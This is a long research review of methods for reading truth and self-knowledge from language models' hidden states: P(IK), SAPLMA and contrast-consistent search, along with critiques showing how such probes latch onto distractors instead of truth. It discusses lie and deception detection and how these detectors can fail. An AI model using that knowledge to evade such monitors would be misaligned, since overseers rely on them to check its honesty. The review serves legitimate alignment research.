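Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, describe Mielke and colleagues' paper as perhaps the most similar to their own. They worked at the AI company Anthropic and had the more ambitious goal of eventually training honest AI systems. They argued that a system must first be able to recognise what it does and does not know.

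They measured this in two ways. P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is correct. The researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model gave to "True", so they needed no extra classifier. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated from the question alone.

To train P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question from the model. If 20 were correct, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a small output to the model, called a value head, which reads the last token of the question and predicts the label.

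The labels are imperfect. Owain Evans, who commented on the draft, pointed out that a model asked to name a composite (non-prime) number between 1 and 100 could pick numbers at random and still be right about three-quarters of the time. It would then appear to know the answer fairly well.

Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with the value head, so P(IK) is also not a probe in the strict sense. The training could have changed the hidden states to make the prediction easier. The results therefore show that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that it already represented this information before the training.

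For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the AUROC for separating questions it mostly got right from the rest was:

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Filling in a missing word | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

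Training on trivia carried over very well to arithmetic but only slightly to filling in missing words. The probabilities were often badly off on new tasks, usually too low. Even so, P(IK) changed sensibly with new information. The model assigned an 18% probability to knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the figure rose to 78%, although they had trained P(IK) only on questions without added text.

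Kadavath and colleagues saw that P(IK) might be measuring how hard a question is for any model. To check, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training texts, on the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Only A answered 650 of these questions correctly, and only B answered the other 826 correctly. If P(IK) measured difficulty alone, each model's average P(IK) should be about the same on both sets.

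| Trivia questions | Mean P(IK) from A | Mean P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly by A alone | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Answered correctly by B alone | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher values to the questions it could answer itself, but only by about six points. In a second test, the researchers trained each model to predict which questions the other could answer. B was better than A at predicting B's knowledge, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. For A's knowledge, both scored 0.863. So P(IK) contains some information specific to the model, but the other model could predict most of it.

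They also tried to detect hallucination without any training, by checking how much a model's answers to the same question varied. A model that has learned an answer should give much the same one every time. This worked to some extent for trivia, but on programming problems it became less reliable as models grew, because larger models produced many different correct solutions.

Kadavath and colleagues cite the ELK report and thank Paul Christiano, its first author, for helpful discussions. They share the report's concern about how AI systems will behave when they know things that people don't. They also concede that their analysis can't distinguish the truth from what humans say, which is the difference between the two reporters in the ELK report. The ELK agenda may well have influenced the questions they asked, but their method shows less sign of it, since the nearest predecessor they name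 dates from 2020 and every training label depends on an answer that people can check.

### Why a model might have to represent truth

In April 2023 Amos Azaria of Ariel University and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University posted *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, which they published that December. It presents a method called SAPLMA, short for Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations. They give hallucination as their motive, because language models state false information confidently and compellingly, and believing it may harm people.

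Azaria and Mitchell begin by arguing that a good language model needs some internal notion of whether a sentence is true, because a sentence's truth affects what comes next. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that this is a misconception from the past, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well must somehow distinguish the two sentences, so its hidden states should contain information about truth, and a classifier should be able to extract it.

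If so, it may seem odd that models write false sentences at all. Azaria and Mitchell offer three explanations:

- A model writes one token at a time and can't go back. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible opening, since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.
- There may be many ways to put the truth and only one obvious falsehood. Each true version then gets a small share of the probability, and the falsehood can beat every one of them.
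- Models often choose words partly at random, and sometimes the unlucky word makes the sentence false.

In each case, the model's hidden states might reflect the mistake once the sentence is complete, even though the model did not avoid making it. A detector could then flag the sentence as doubtful, or delete it and have the model generate a new one.

The ELK report contains a very similar argument, in which the SmartVault's predictor has to represent a robber's tampering to predict the misleading video. Azaria and Mitchell do not cite the report and did not need it, because the idea that good prediction requires a good model of the world comes naturally to anyone who works on prediction.

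Their argument gives a good reason to expect something like truth in the hidden states for well-known claims, but much less reason to expect truth in general. What follows a false sentence depends on who is writing. In a novel, or on a website for people who reject modern astronomy, "The sun orbits the Earth" may be followed by similar claims. A model could predict such texts by representing which claims people tend to dispute and who disputes them. That would coincide almost perfectly with falsehood for famous errors but not for obscure ones, because hardly any text corrects the claim that the Moroccan town of Tiztoutine is in Niger, another of Azaria and Mitchell's examples.

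### The True-False dataset and the classifier

To test the idea, Azaria and Mitchell needed clearly true or false statements on several separate topics. They could not find a suitable collection, so they made one with 6,084 statements: 1,458 about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 general scientific facts.

For every topic except scientific facts, they generated statements from a table of facts. The row for hydrogen, for example, gives the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false statement, they took the value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Some of the statements are clumsy ("The llama has a diet of herbivore") or bizarre, such as one that gives a whale another animal's termite-eating snout. For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and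 then for their opposites, and removed 48 statements that at least one of two human checkers questioned.

Azaria and Mitchell fed each statement to two language models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, and saved the activation of the final token. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 entries in each activation. The researchers expected the last layer to mainly encode information about the next word and the early layers to encode simple features of the text, so they tried layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32, with a separate classifier for each.

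The classifier is a network with three hidden layers. For an activation h, it computes

h₁ = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), with 256 entries

h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), with 128 entries

h₃ = ReLU(W₃h₂ + b₃), with 64 entries

p = sigmoid(w · h₃ + b)

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and p is the probability that the statement is true. Training consists of five passes through the data, and Azaria and Mitchell did not tune the settings. The network has about 1.09 million adjustable numbers, where a linear probe on the same activations would have 4,097.

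That is a lot for roughly 5,000 training statements, so memorisation is a real risk. The main safeguard is that Azaria and Mitchell tested the classifier on a topic left out of its training data. To get the result for cities, they trained it on the other five topics, and they did the same for each topic in turn. Memorising facts about animals would not help the classifier judge statements about cities.

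They also trained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels, much as in a control task. It got 62.5% of its training data right, compared with 86.4% when trained on the real labels. They conclude that the network could not memorise everything and must have found some structure in the data. That seems right, though longer training might well have let it memorise more. The structure was partly specific to the training topics, since accuracy fell from 86.4% on those topics to 71% on new ones.

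### Results

These are the accuracies for OPT-6.7b, in per cent. Half the statements are true, so guessing gives 50.

| Method | Cities | Inventions | Elements | Animals | Companies | Facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, layer 32 | 78.0 | 57.0 | 57.6 | 60.2 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| SAPLMA, layer 28 | 77.3 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 72.5 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| SAPLMA, layer 24 | 79.6 | 67.1 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 77.6 | 68.7 | 68.9 |
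| SAPLMA, layer 20 | 81.3 | 72.7 | 62.0 | 60.6 | 81.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| SAPLMA, layer 16 | 74.4 | 64.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 75.7 | 62.4 | 65.2 |
| BERT embeddings | 53.6 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 55.3 | 53.0 | 54.3 |
| Prompt with 3 examples | 54.1 | 48.0 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 55.4 | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Prompt with 5 examples | 54.2 | 48.0 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 55.4 | 51.5 | 53.7 |
| "It is true that..." | 52.3 | 50.7 | 56.9 | 48.5 | 68.8 | 58.4 | 55.9 |

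For the BERT row, Azaria and Mitchell used the same classifier on BERT's embeddings of the statements. Its poor score is good evidence that wording alone doesn't reveal whether a statement is true. Mielke and colleagues' calibrator had done badly on the same comparison. For the two prompt rows, Azaria and Mitchell showed OPT a few labelled statements on the same topic and then asked it about a new one. For the last row, they compared the probability OPT gave to a statement after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that".

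Llama 2 did much better. From layer 16, the classifier scored 92.2% on cities, 89.4% on inventions, 69.4% on elements, 77.7% on animals, 86.6% on companies and 82.5% on scientific facts, an average of 83.0%. The two ends of the paper's headline range, 71% and 83%, are therefore the averages for each model at its best layer. Azaria and Mitchell chose the best layers using the test results, so both figures are slightly inflated. They did not report how well Llama 2 did when prompted, so the paper doesn't show how much the model's hidden states added to its answers.

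The results varied widely by topic. For chemical elements, the classifier using OPT's best layer beat the prompts by only about five points. Azaria and Mitchell did not check what OPT knew, but they suspect that its training texts contained plenty about cities and companies and less about elements and unusual animals, and that the classifier failed where the model lacked the knowledge.

The topics may also be less separate than they appear. "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", "Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States" and "David Schwarz lived in France" come from the cities, companies and inventions topics, but each connects a name with a country. These three topics also have the highest scores for both models. A classifier that had learned whether a name and a country belong together would do well on all three without learning anything about truth in general. Holding out all statements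 about countries would have been a better test.

Azaria and Mitchell also compared SAPLMA with the most obvious alternative, the probability the language model assigns to the whole sentence. That probability depends heavily on the sentence's length and how common its words are. OPT gave "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" a probability about 400 times as high as "Jennifer Aniston is a female person". The SAPLMA classifier gave the false statement a 0.08 chance of being true and the true one 0.64. But it gave only 0.05 to "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which is true but uses an unusual word for a basketball player.

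Azaria and Mitchell intended their classifier to check what a model itself writes, so they also tested it on 245 statements that OPT had generated. Three people looked up each statement, and they judged 48.6% of the statements true by majority vote. A classifier trained on all six topics was 60% accurate using layer 20, the best layer in the main experiment, and 64% accurate using layer 28. It classified about 70% of the statements as true, so the threshold of 0.5 was evidently too low. They used 30% of the statements to choose a new threshold and tested on the rest. Accuracy using layer 28 rose to 71%, with an average threshold of 0.88. They had no good explanation for why layer 28 did better than layer 20 on these statements.

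GPT-4 got 84% of the same statements right when asked directly. A stronger model that only read the text was thus a better detector than a classifier with access to OPT's hidden states, though also far more expensive. Some errors came from vague statements. All three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter.

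The 245 statements are a small part of the evidence, and people wrote or assembled nearly all the others. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024) criticises all these studies for examining text that did not come solely from the model whose hidden states they read. Detecting false statements from another source differs from detecting a model's own mistakes, and the drop from 71% to 60% at layer 20 suggests that success at the first may not fully carry over to the second.

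Despite the paper's title, no language model lies in any of these experiments. A lie has to contradict what the model believes according to some independent test, and the obvious test is to ask it. When Azaria and Mitchell asked OPT whether statements were true without giving it examples, it was right at most 52% of the time. Its answers therefore give almost no evidence of what it believed, and the classifier is the only evidence that it believed anything. Azaria and Mitchell put "believes" in quotation marks throughout, but they were less careful in the title.

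### What SAPLMA took from earlier work

Azaria and Mitchell's preprint of April 2023 does not cite the ELK report, Mielke and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues, or the linguists' probing studies. It also does not cite contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues had posted four months earlier. CCS looks for a truth direction without labels by using the consistency between a statement and its negation. The literature the preprint discusses covers hallucination in translation and summarisation, fact-checking datasets, and ways of improving models through prompts or further training. Azaria and Mitchell call their work unique in using hidden activations to judge whether generated statements are true, which was already incorrect at the time.

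Azaria and Mitchell provide one faint link to the linguists by discussing a 2022 paper on hallucinated translations co-written by Elena Voita, who had also developed the description-length approach to probing. The paper detects hallucinations by measuring how much the original sentence contributed to the translation, so it examines the model's internal workings but does not use a true/false classifier.

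The published version of December 2023 adds a discussion of CCS. Before it appeared, Levinstein and Herrmann had criticised SAPLMA and CCS in the same paper. Azaria and Mitchell do not say why they added the discussion. The OPT results that appear in both versions are identical, so CCS had no visible effect on the method.

The passage dismisses CCS as impractical on the grounds that it requires rephrasing each statement as a question, running the model on two versions of it, and training on data from the same topic as the test. The first two requirements are inconvenient for a detector meant to run while a model writes. The third is doubtful, because Burns and colleagues had reported that their probes often worked on datasets they had not been trained on.

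Azaria and Mitchell say that CCS improves on asking the model directly by only about 4%, while SAPLMA improves on it by nearly 20%, but comparing these figures is misleading. The second figure matches the gap between SAPLMA's average of 71% for OPT and the 52% that OPT could not exceed when asked without examples.

The main problem is that the two gains start from different baselines. OPT was barely better than a coin toss when asked, so a probe could show a large gain by finding almost any information in its hidden states. A probe can gain at most 15 points over a model that already answers 85% of questions correctly. The 4% figure is an average over other models and datasets, where asking the model worked considerably better.

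The two methods also differ in that SAPLMA was trained on thousands of correctly labeled statements, whereas CCS is designed to work without labels. A supervised classifier should normally do better, and SAPLMA's win is little evidence of how the methods would compare where nobody can supply labels, which is the situation ELK is about. However, SAPLMA was tested on a topic it had not seen in training, which made its task harder.

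Finally, the type of model matters. Bashkansky and colleagues (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, investigated why CCS performs poorly on autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it. OPT and Llama 2 are both autoregressive. CCS might therefore have done even worse than 4% on OPT, or it might have done better because OPT's own answers were so bad. Finding out would require running both methods on the same model and statements, which Azaria and Mitchell did not do.

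SAPLMA is nevertheless strong evidence that truth probes would have appeared without ELK. Its authors used a standard neural network as the classifier, assembled their own data, and wanted to reduce hallucination. Israel's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Israel Innovation Authority funded the work. The preprint appeared sixteen months after the ELK report, so ELK could have influenced it indirectly. ELK could not have influenced Mielke and colleagues' original work, which had used a chatbot's hidden states to predict its mistakes earlier.

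## Contrast-consistent search, the method closest to eliciting latent knowledge

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) addresses cases SAPLMA doesn't cover, where nobody can supply labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* in December 2022, a year after the ELK report. They worried that models trained to imitate people would repeat people's mistakes, and that models trained to please human raters would make mistakes the raters couldn't detect.

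Contrast-consistent search is based on the idea that truth has a logical structure that few other properties share. The answer to a clear-cut question can't be both yes and no. If a model represents which answer is true, some direction in its activations should satisfy that rule, and searching for such directions might find the one that represents truth without anyone supplying the answers.

### How the search works

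1. Write each yes-no question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". This is a contrast pair. One version is true, but the method does not use the information about which.
2. Run both versions through the frozen model and save the activation of the last token.
3. Normalise the activations. The two versions differ in truth, but they also differ in ending with "Yes" or "No", which is much easier to detect. To remove that difference, subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".
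4. Train a linear probe with a sigmoid, which turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ (the "Yes" version is true) and p⁻ (the "No" version is true).

With no labels to learn from, the probe's training consists of minimising the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when at least one of them is zero. Some examples show why CCS needs both:

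| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The method needs both losses because a probe could reduce the consistency loss to zero by outputting 0.5 for every statement, or the confidence loss by outputting 0 for every statement. The trained probe's probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row these are 0.9 and 0.8, so the probability is 0.85.

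That figure doesn't measure how certain the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe outputting 0.6 and 0.4 could always lower its loss by outputting 0.99 and 0.01 instead, however unsure the model is.

The first two rows of the table have the same loss although they give opposite answers. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups, but it can't determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which uses one bit of information from the test labels and prevents any CCS probe from scoring below 50%. They also suggested a way to avoid using the labels. If two statements fall into different groups, exactly one is true, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group that contains this joined statement must be the false one. Bashkansky and colleagues later used such conjunctions to make the method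 fully unsupervised.

### Six models and ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten existing datasets. The tasks included deciding whether a film review was positive, which topic an article was about, whether one sentence followed from another, and how a story ended. In most of them the model judges a given text, so "true" usually means that a label is right for that text, not that a claim about the world is correct.

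They compared CCS with simply asking the model and taking the more probable answer. Because models often favour one answer whatever the question, they also tried a calibrated version, which shifts the threshold until each answer comes up half the time. As a ceiling they used a linear probe trained with the correct labels. These are the accuracies, in per cent, averaged over all datasets and about nine wordings of each task:

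| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 62.8 |
| Asking, calibrated | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat calibrated prompting by four points on average, closing about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and the supervised probe. Most of that gain came from T5. The average gain on the other four models was under two points, and CCS did worse than calibrated prompting on RoBERTa. CCS was less sensitive to the wording of the task, with a standard deviation across wordings of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1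 for calibrated prompting.

It was still surprising that CCS, which used neither labels nor outputs, could compete with the model's own answers at all. One test shows particularly well that CCS can find more information than the output contains. Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in hidden words and placed the label in the middle of each Amazon review prompt, so the output at the last token should contain little information about it. An adapted form of calibrated prompting scored 71.6%, and CCS scored 93.7%.

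The probes also transferred between tasks. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset itself. However, Burns and colleagues normalised the activations of each new dataset separately, which requires a batch of examples from it. So Azaria and Mitchell's complaint that CCS needs data from the test topic is partly right, although the data can be unlabelled.

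In the experiment closest to lie detection, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, for instance that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped that the model would imitate these and answer wrongly even when it "knew" better. The misleading prefix had little effect on most of the models, but it cut UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on UnifiedQA rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

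A footnote in the paper casts doubt on the interpretation that CCS was reading knowledge behind a false answer. The models behaved much the same when the answers in the prefix were correct, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy just by being unlike the text UnifiedQA was trained on. In that case, the model was confused rather than misled. An appendix offers some evidence that the model was imitating the prefix, which contains several numerical answers. After reading it, UnifiedQA gave high probabilities to numbers when asked about film reviews, but confusion would explain this about as well. The result also held only on UnifiedQA's encoder. On the decoder, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

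Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test. They proposed lie detection as a good stress test for others to try.

### What Burns took from ELK

The paper discusses ELK in one short passage on related work. Burns and colleagues write that their problem, like ELK, concerns eliciting a model's knowledge where people can't evaluate it. They add that ELK is framed as a worst-case theoretical problem, while they treat theirs as an empirical one that researchers can make progress on with current models. They thank Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, then his colleague at the Alignment Research Center, for discussions about the longer-term impacts of the work. They also thank Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for early suggestions about experiments.

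In a companion post for alignment researchers, Burns says that his problem resembles ELK in many ways, but that he is happy to give up on a worst-case guarantee and rely on whatever useful structure real networks turn out to have. He acknowledges that the paper does not show that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, that CCS can catch an actively deceptive model, or that it can separate what a model believes from what a human would say. This last gap is the ELK report's central difficulty, the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator.

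His proposal for closing it, which nobody had tested, rests on a guess that a future model will represent only a few "truth-like" features. Researchers could find them all with something like CCS and then compare them on questions too hard for any human. A feature that tracks human opinion should give probabilities near 50% on such questions, while one that tracks the model's own belief should give confident answers.

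A linear probe is probably too simple to learn how to make its answers look consistent, which is the failure the breaker in the ELK report imagined for such methods. But it could still find a feature the model already computes to predict what people will say, and that feature would be just as consistent as one that tracks the truth.

The method combined parts from elsewhere, including standard linear probes and datasets. Burns says he began with a strong intuition that such a method should be possible, and first got it to work by finding the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. He arrived at the idea of a consistency loss only after further versions. The paper compares that early method to a 2016 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had found a "gender direction" in word embeddings from pairs such as "she" and "he". When it raises the concern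 about models trained to produce falsehoods, the paper cites work on truthful AI published in 2021, before the ELK report.

ELK thus influenced CCS less than its reputation suggests, though more than it influenced SAPLMA. Burns knew the problem, discussed his work with the people who had posed it, and described his aim in relation to theirs. An Open Philanthropy fellowship supported him. It is unclear whether he would have built much the same method without the ELK report, since concern about knowledge that people can't check already appeared in the literature he cites.

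### Does consistency single out truth?

CCS depends on the claim that few features other than truth obey the rule about negation. In fact a great many do. Levinstein and Herrmann show this with elementary probability. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

because exactly one of the two must hold. If P is "most people believe it", a probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" is perfectly consistent. Adding the other laws of probability as further checks would exclude some alternatives, but it would not come close to isolating truth.

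Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove a stronger result about the CCS loss itself. Choose any yes-or-no feature of the question, however silly, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

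since either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe has a perfect score and answers "Yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any desired set of answers, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those answers. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the desired one, the new probe replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected confidence loss here, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, because the original is unintentionally biased towards low probabilities. With this correction, both pairs have a total loss of 0.02.

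These theorems don't prove that CCS will find such probes in practice, because a linear probe may be unable to compute the feature, or training may lead to a different one. But they do show that a low loss alone is not a reason to believe the probe has found truth. Whether it has depends on which features are prominent in real activations.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and two versions of T5. They added "Banana" to the end of half of their prompts about the sentiment of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, CCS accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting points, instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with 100% accuracy. Two simpler unsupervised methods also separated the prompts by the added word.

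It isn't obvious how a CCS probe can do this, because both halves of a contrast pair end with the same word. The probe has to give a high output for "positive. Banana" and a low one for "negative. Banana", then do the reverse for "Shed", so its output must depend on the combination of label and word. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues published a post about the paper, and one of them explained in the comments that the models seem to encode this combination along its own direction, which normalisation doesn't remove.

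Real datasets are unlikely to have the word "banana" added at random, so the next experiment added a randomly chosen opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This resembles the human simulator, although Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probe may only be checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the label. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and the effect appeared clearly only when the prompt stated her opinion several times.

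In a third experiment, Alice never gave her view of the text being judged. The examples in the prompt showed her answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did fairly well on other topics. This is the most worrying of the three results because the distracting feature is a simulated person's attitude rather than a word in the text. The simpler methods and the instruction-trained T5 mostly avoided this error.

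Burns would answer that he expected several truth-like features and planned to sort through them. The two sides disagree about how many there are, and neither had measured the number. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, because a model has to represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people to predict text on the internet. A very capable model might also represent other AI systems that know as much as it does, in which case questions too hard for humans wouldn't distinguish between these features.

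In their post, Farquhar and colleagues, who were working on the ELK problem, say they had been excited about CCS and had tried to build a deception detector by comparing the knowledge it elicited with what the model claimed. They ended up more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for alignment, and 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency methods in general. They wrote that using labels is probably feasible outside the worst case, and named Azaria and Mitchell's work, which had developed independently of ELK, as an example of a good place to start.

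### The contrast pairs do most of the work

Emmons (2023) argues in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* that the contrast pairs, rather than the loss, explain why CCS reaches 71%. The evidence comes from Burns and colleagues' own results. They had also tried subtracting the two normalised activations in each pair and applying principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. This scored 70.1%, and searching for a direction that splits the differences into two clusters scored 70.2%. Subtracting the activations for the same question written with each answer leaves little to vary except which answer is right.

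Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA also tend to give the same answers to individual questions, more often than two independent methods with their accuracies would. They take this as a sign that the consistency condition does little, since PCA ignores it. But Emmons includes a calculation by Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, that complicates this. If X and Y are the scores of the "Yes" and "No" versions along some direction, then after normalisation

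variance of (X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E means the average. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which is a form of confidence. The last term raises the variance when the two scores have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. PCA therefore rewards both properties without anyone having written a special loss. The CCS loss may be unnecessary, but the agreement between the two methods doesn't show that consistency is irrelevant.

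The accuracies are also high partly because some of the datasets are easy. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested probes with random weights and no training. On some easy datasets they averaged 75%, helped by the rule that reverses any score below 50%. He suggested that future work use this figure as the baseline instead of 50%.

Roger also tested whether CCS finds the one direction that represents truth. He trained a probe, prevented the next one from using the first one's direction, and repeated this 20 times. Accuracy fell only slightly, and for UnifiedQA the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. But removing a single different direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, reduced the accuracy of every later linear probe to about 50%. CCS had evidently found only part of the linear information about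 truth.

One of the CCS authors replied beneath Roger's post that beating random probes by 95% to 75% is a large improvement, because it cuts the number of errors to a fifth. The reply also addressed the 20 directions, noting that the paper had never claimed to find a unique one. If true and false answers form two well-separated clusters, many different lines will divide them and give nearly the same answers. On this view Roger had found one truth-like feature 20 times, and his experiment with the averages supports that. This is a good reply to the claim that these datasets contain many rival features, but it doesn't answer the Alice experiments, where the probe found a feature that gave different answers.

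### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS and SAPLMA on LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta. They began by repeating Azaria and Mitchell's test on held-out topics, which worked about as well as before. Then they negated the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For the final attempt they added more training data: the original statements on the test topic, and labelled negations from another topic. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

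| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, more training data | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies, more training data | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

Scores well below 50% are more informative than scores near it. The classifiers often responded to negated facts as though the "not" were absent, which suggests they had learned something like whether the words belong together. Such a classifier would do well on "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and badly on "Tripoli is not a city in Libya". Later researchers found that much of the failure arose because the direction that separates true from false negated statements is partly different from the one for affirmative statements, so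 the failure doesn't mean the model lacks a representation of truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection would remain even if a classifier passed this test. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of whatever an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are accurate and rest entirely on the uncle's information, but they aren't his beliefs, because the uncle acts on different beliefs. A supervised probe is likewise trained to be accurate, so its output needn't match anything the model itself relies on.

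For CCS, they paired each statement with its negation. The probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", the difference that normalisation was supposed to remove.

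This test was harder for CCS than the original experiments. LLaMA is autoregressive, and CCS had already done poorly on GPT-J, the only autoregressive model in the original paper. The reported probes also had a hidden layer of 100 units. Subtracting averages removes the simplest trace of a "not", but such probes can use subtler traces that a linear probe would miss. Levinstein and Herrmann say that other set-ups gave similar results. They accept that a better normalisation probably exists but doubt that it would make CCS work, because removing one distracting feature leaves all the other consistent features.

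### From CCS to quirky models and back to labels

EleutherAI had set out to extend CCS, but the project's best-known result came from a supervised linear probe. Mallen and colleagues experimented with "quirky" models, which made errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and found that logistic regression on contrast pairs worked best. This method kept Burns's way of presenting each question with both answers but replaced his loss with ordinary labels. It recovered 89% of the AUROC gap, but only 75% when the researchers trained it on easy questions and tested it on harder ones.

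This design is closer to the ELK report than CCS is in one important way, because its probe, like the report's reporter, learns from labelled easy cases and must still output what the model knows on hard ones. Mallen and colleagues built an experiment that measures how well probes do this.

Unsupervised search has continued on a smaller scale. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard type of matrix equation with an exact solution, and got similar accuracy without the original training procedure. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal adapted it to test whether a model's internal representations stay consistent between matched harmful and safe statements. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail when a dataset has unequal numbers of each answer. Every dataset in Burns and colleagues' experiments had equal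 numbers, which someone can arrange only by knowing the answers, so their experiments depended indirectly on labels.

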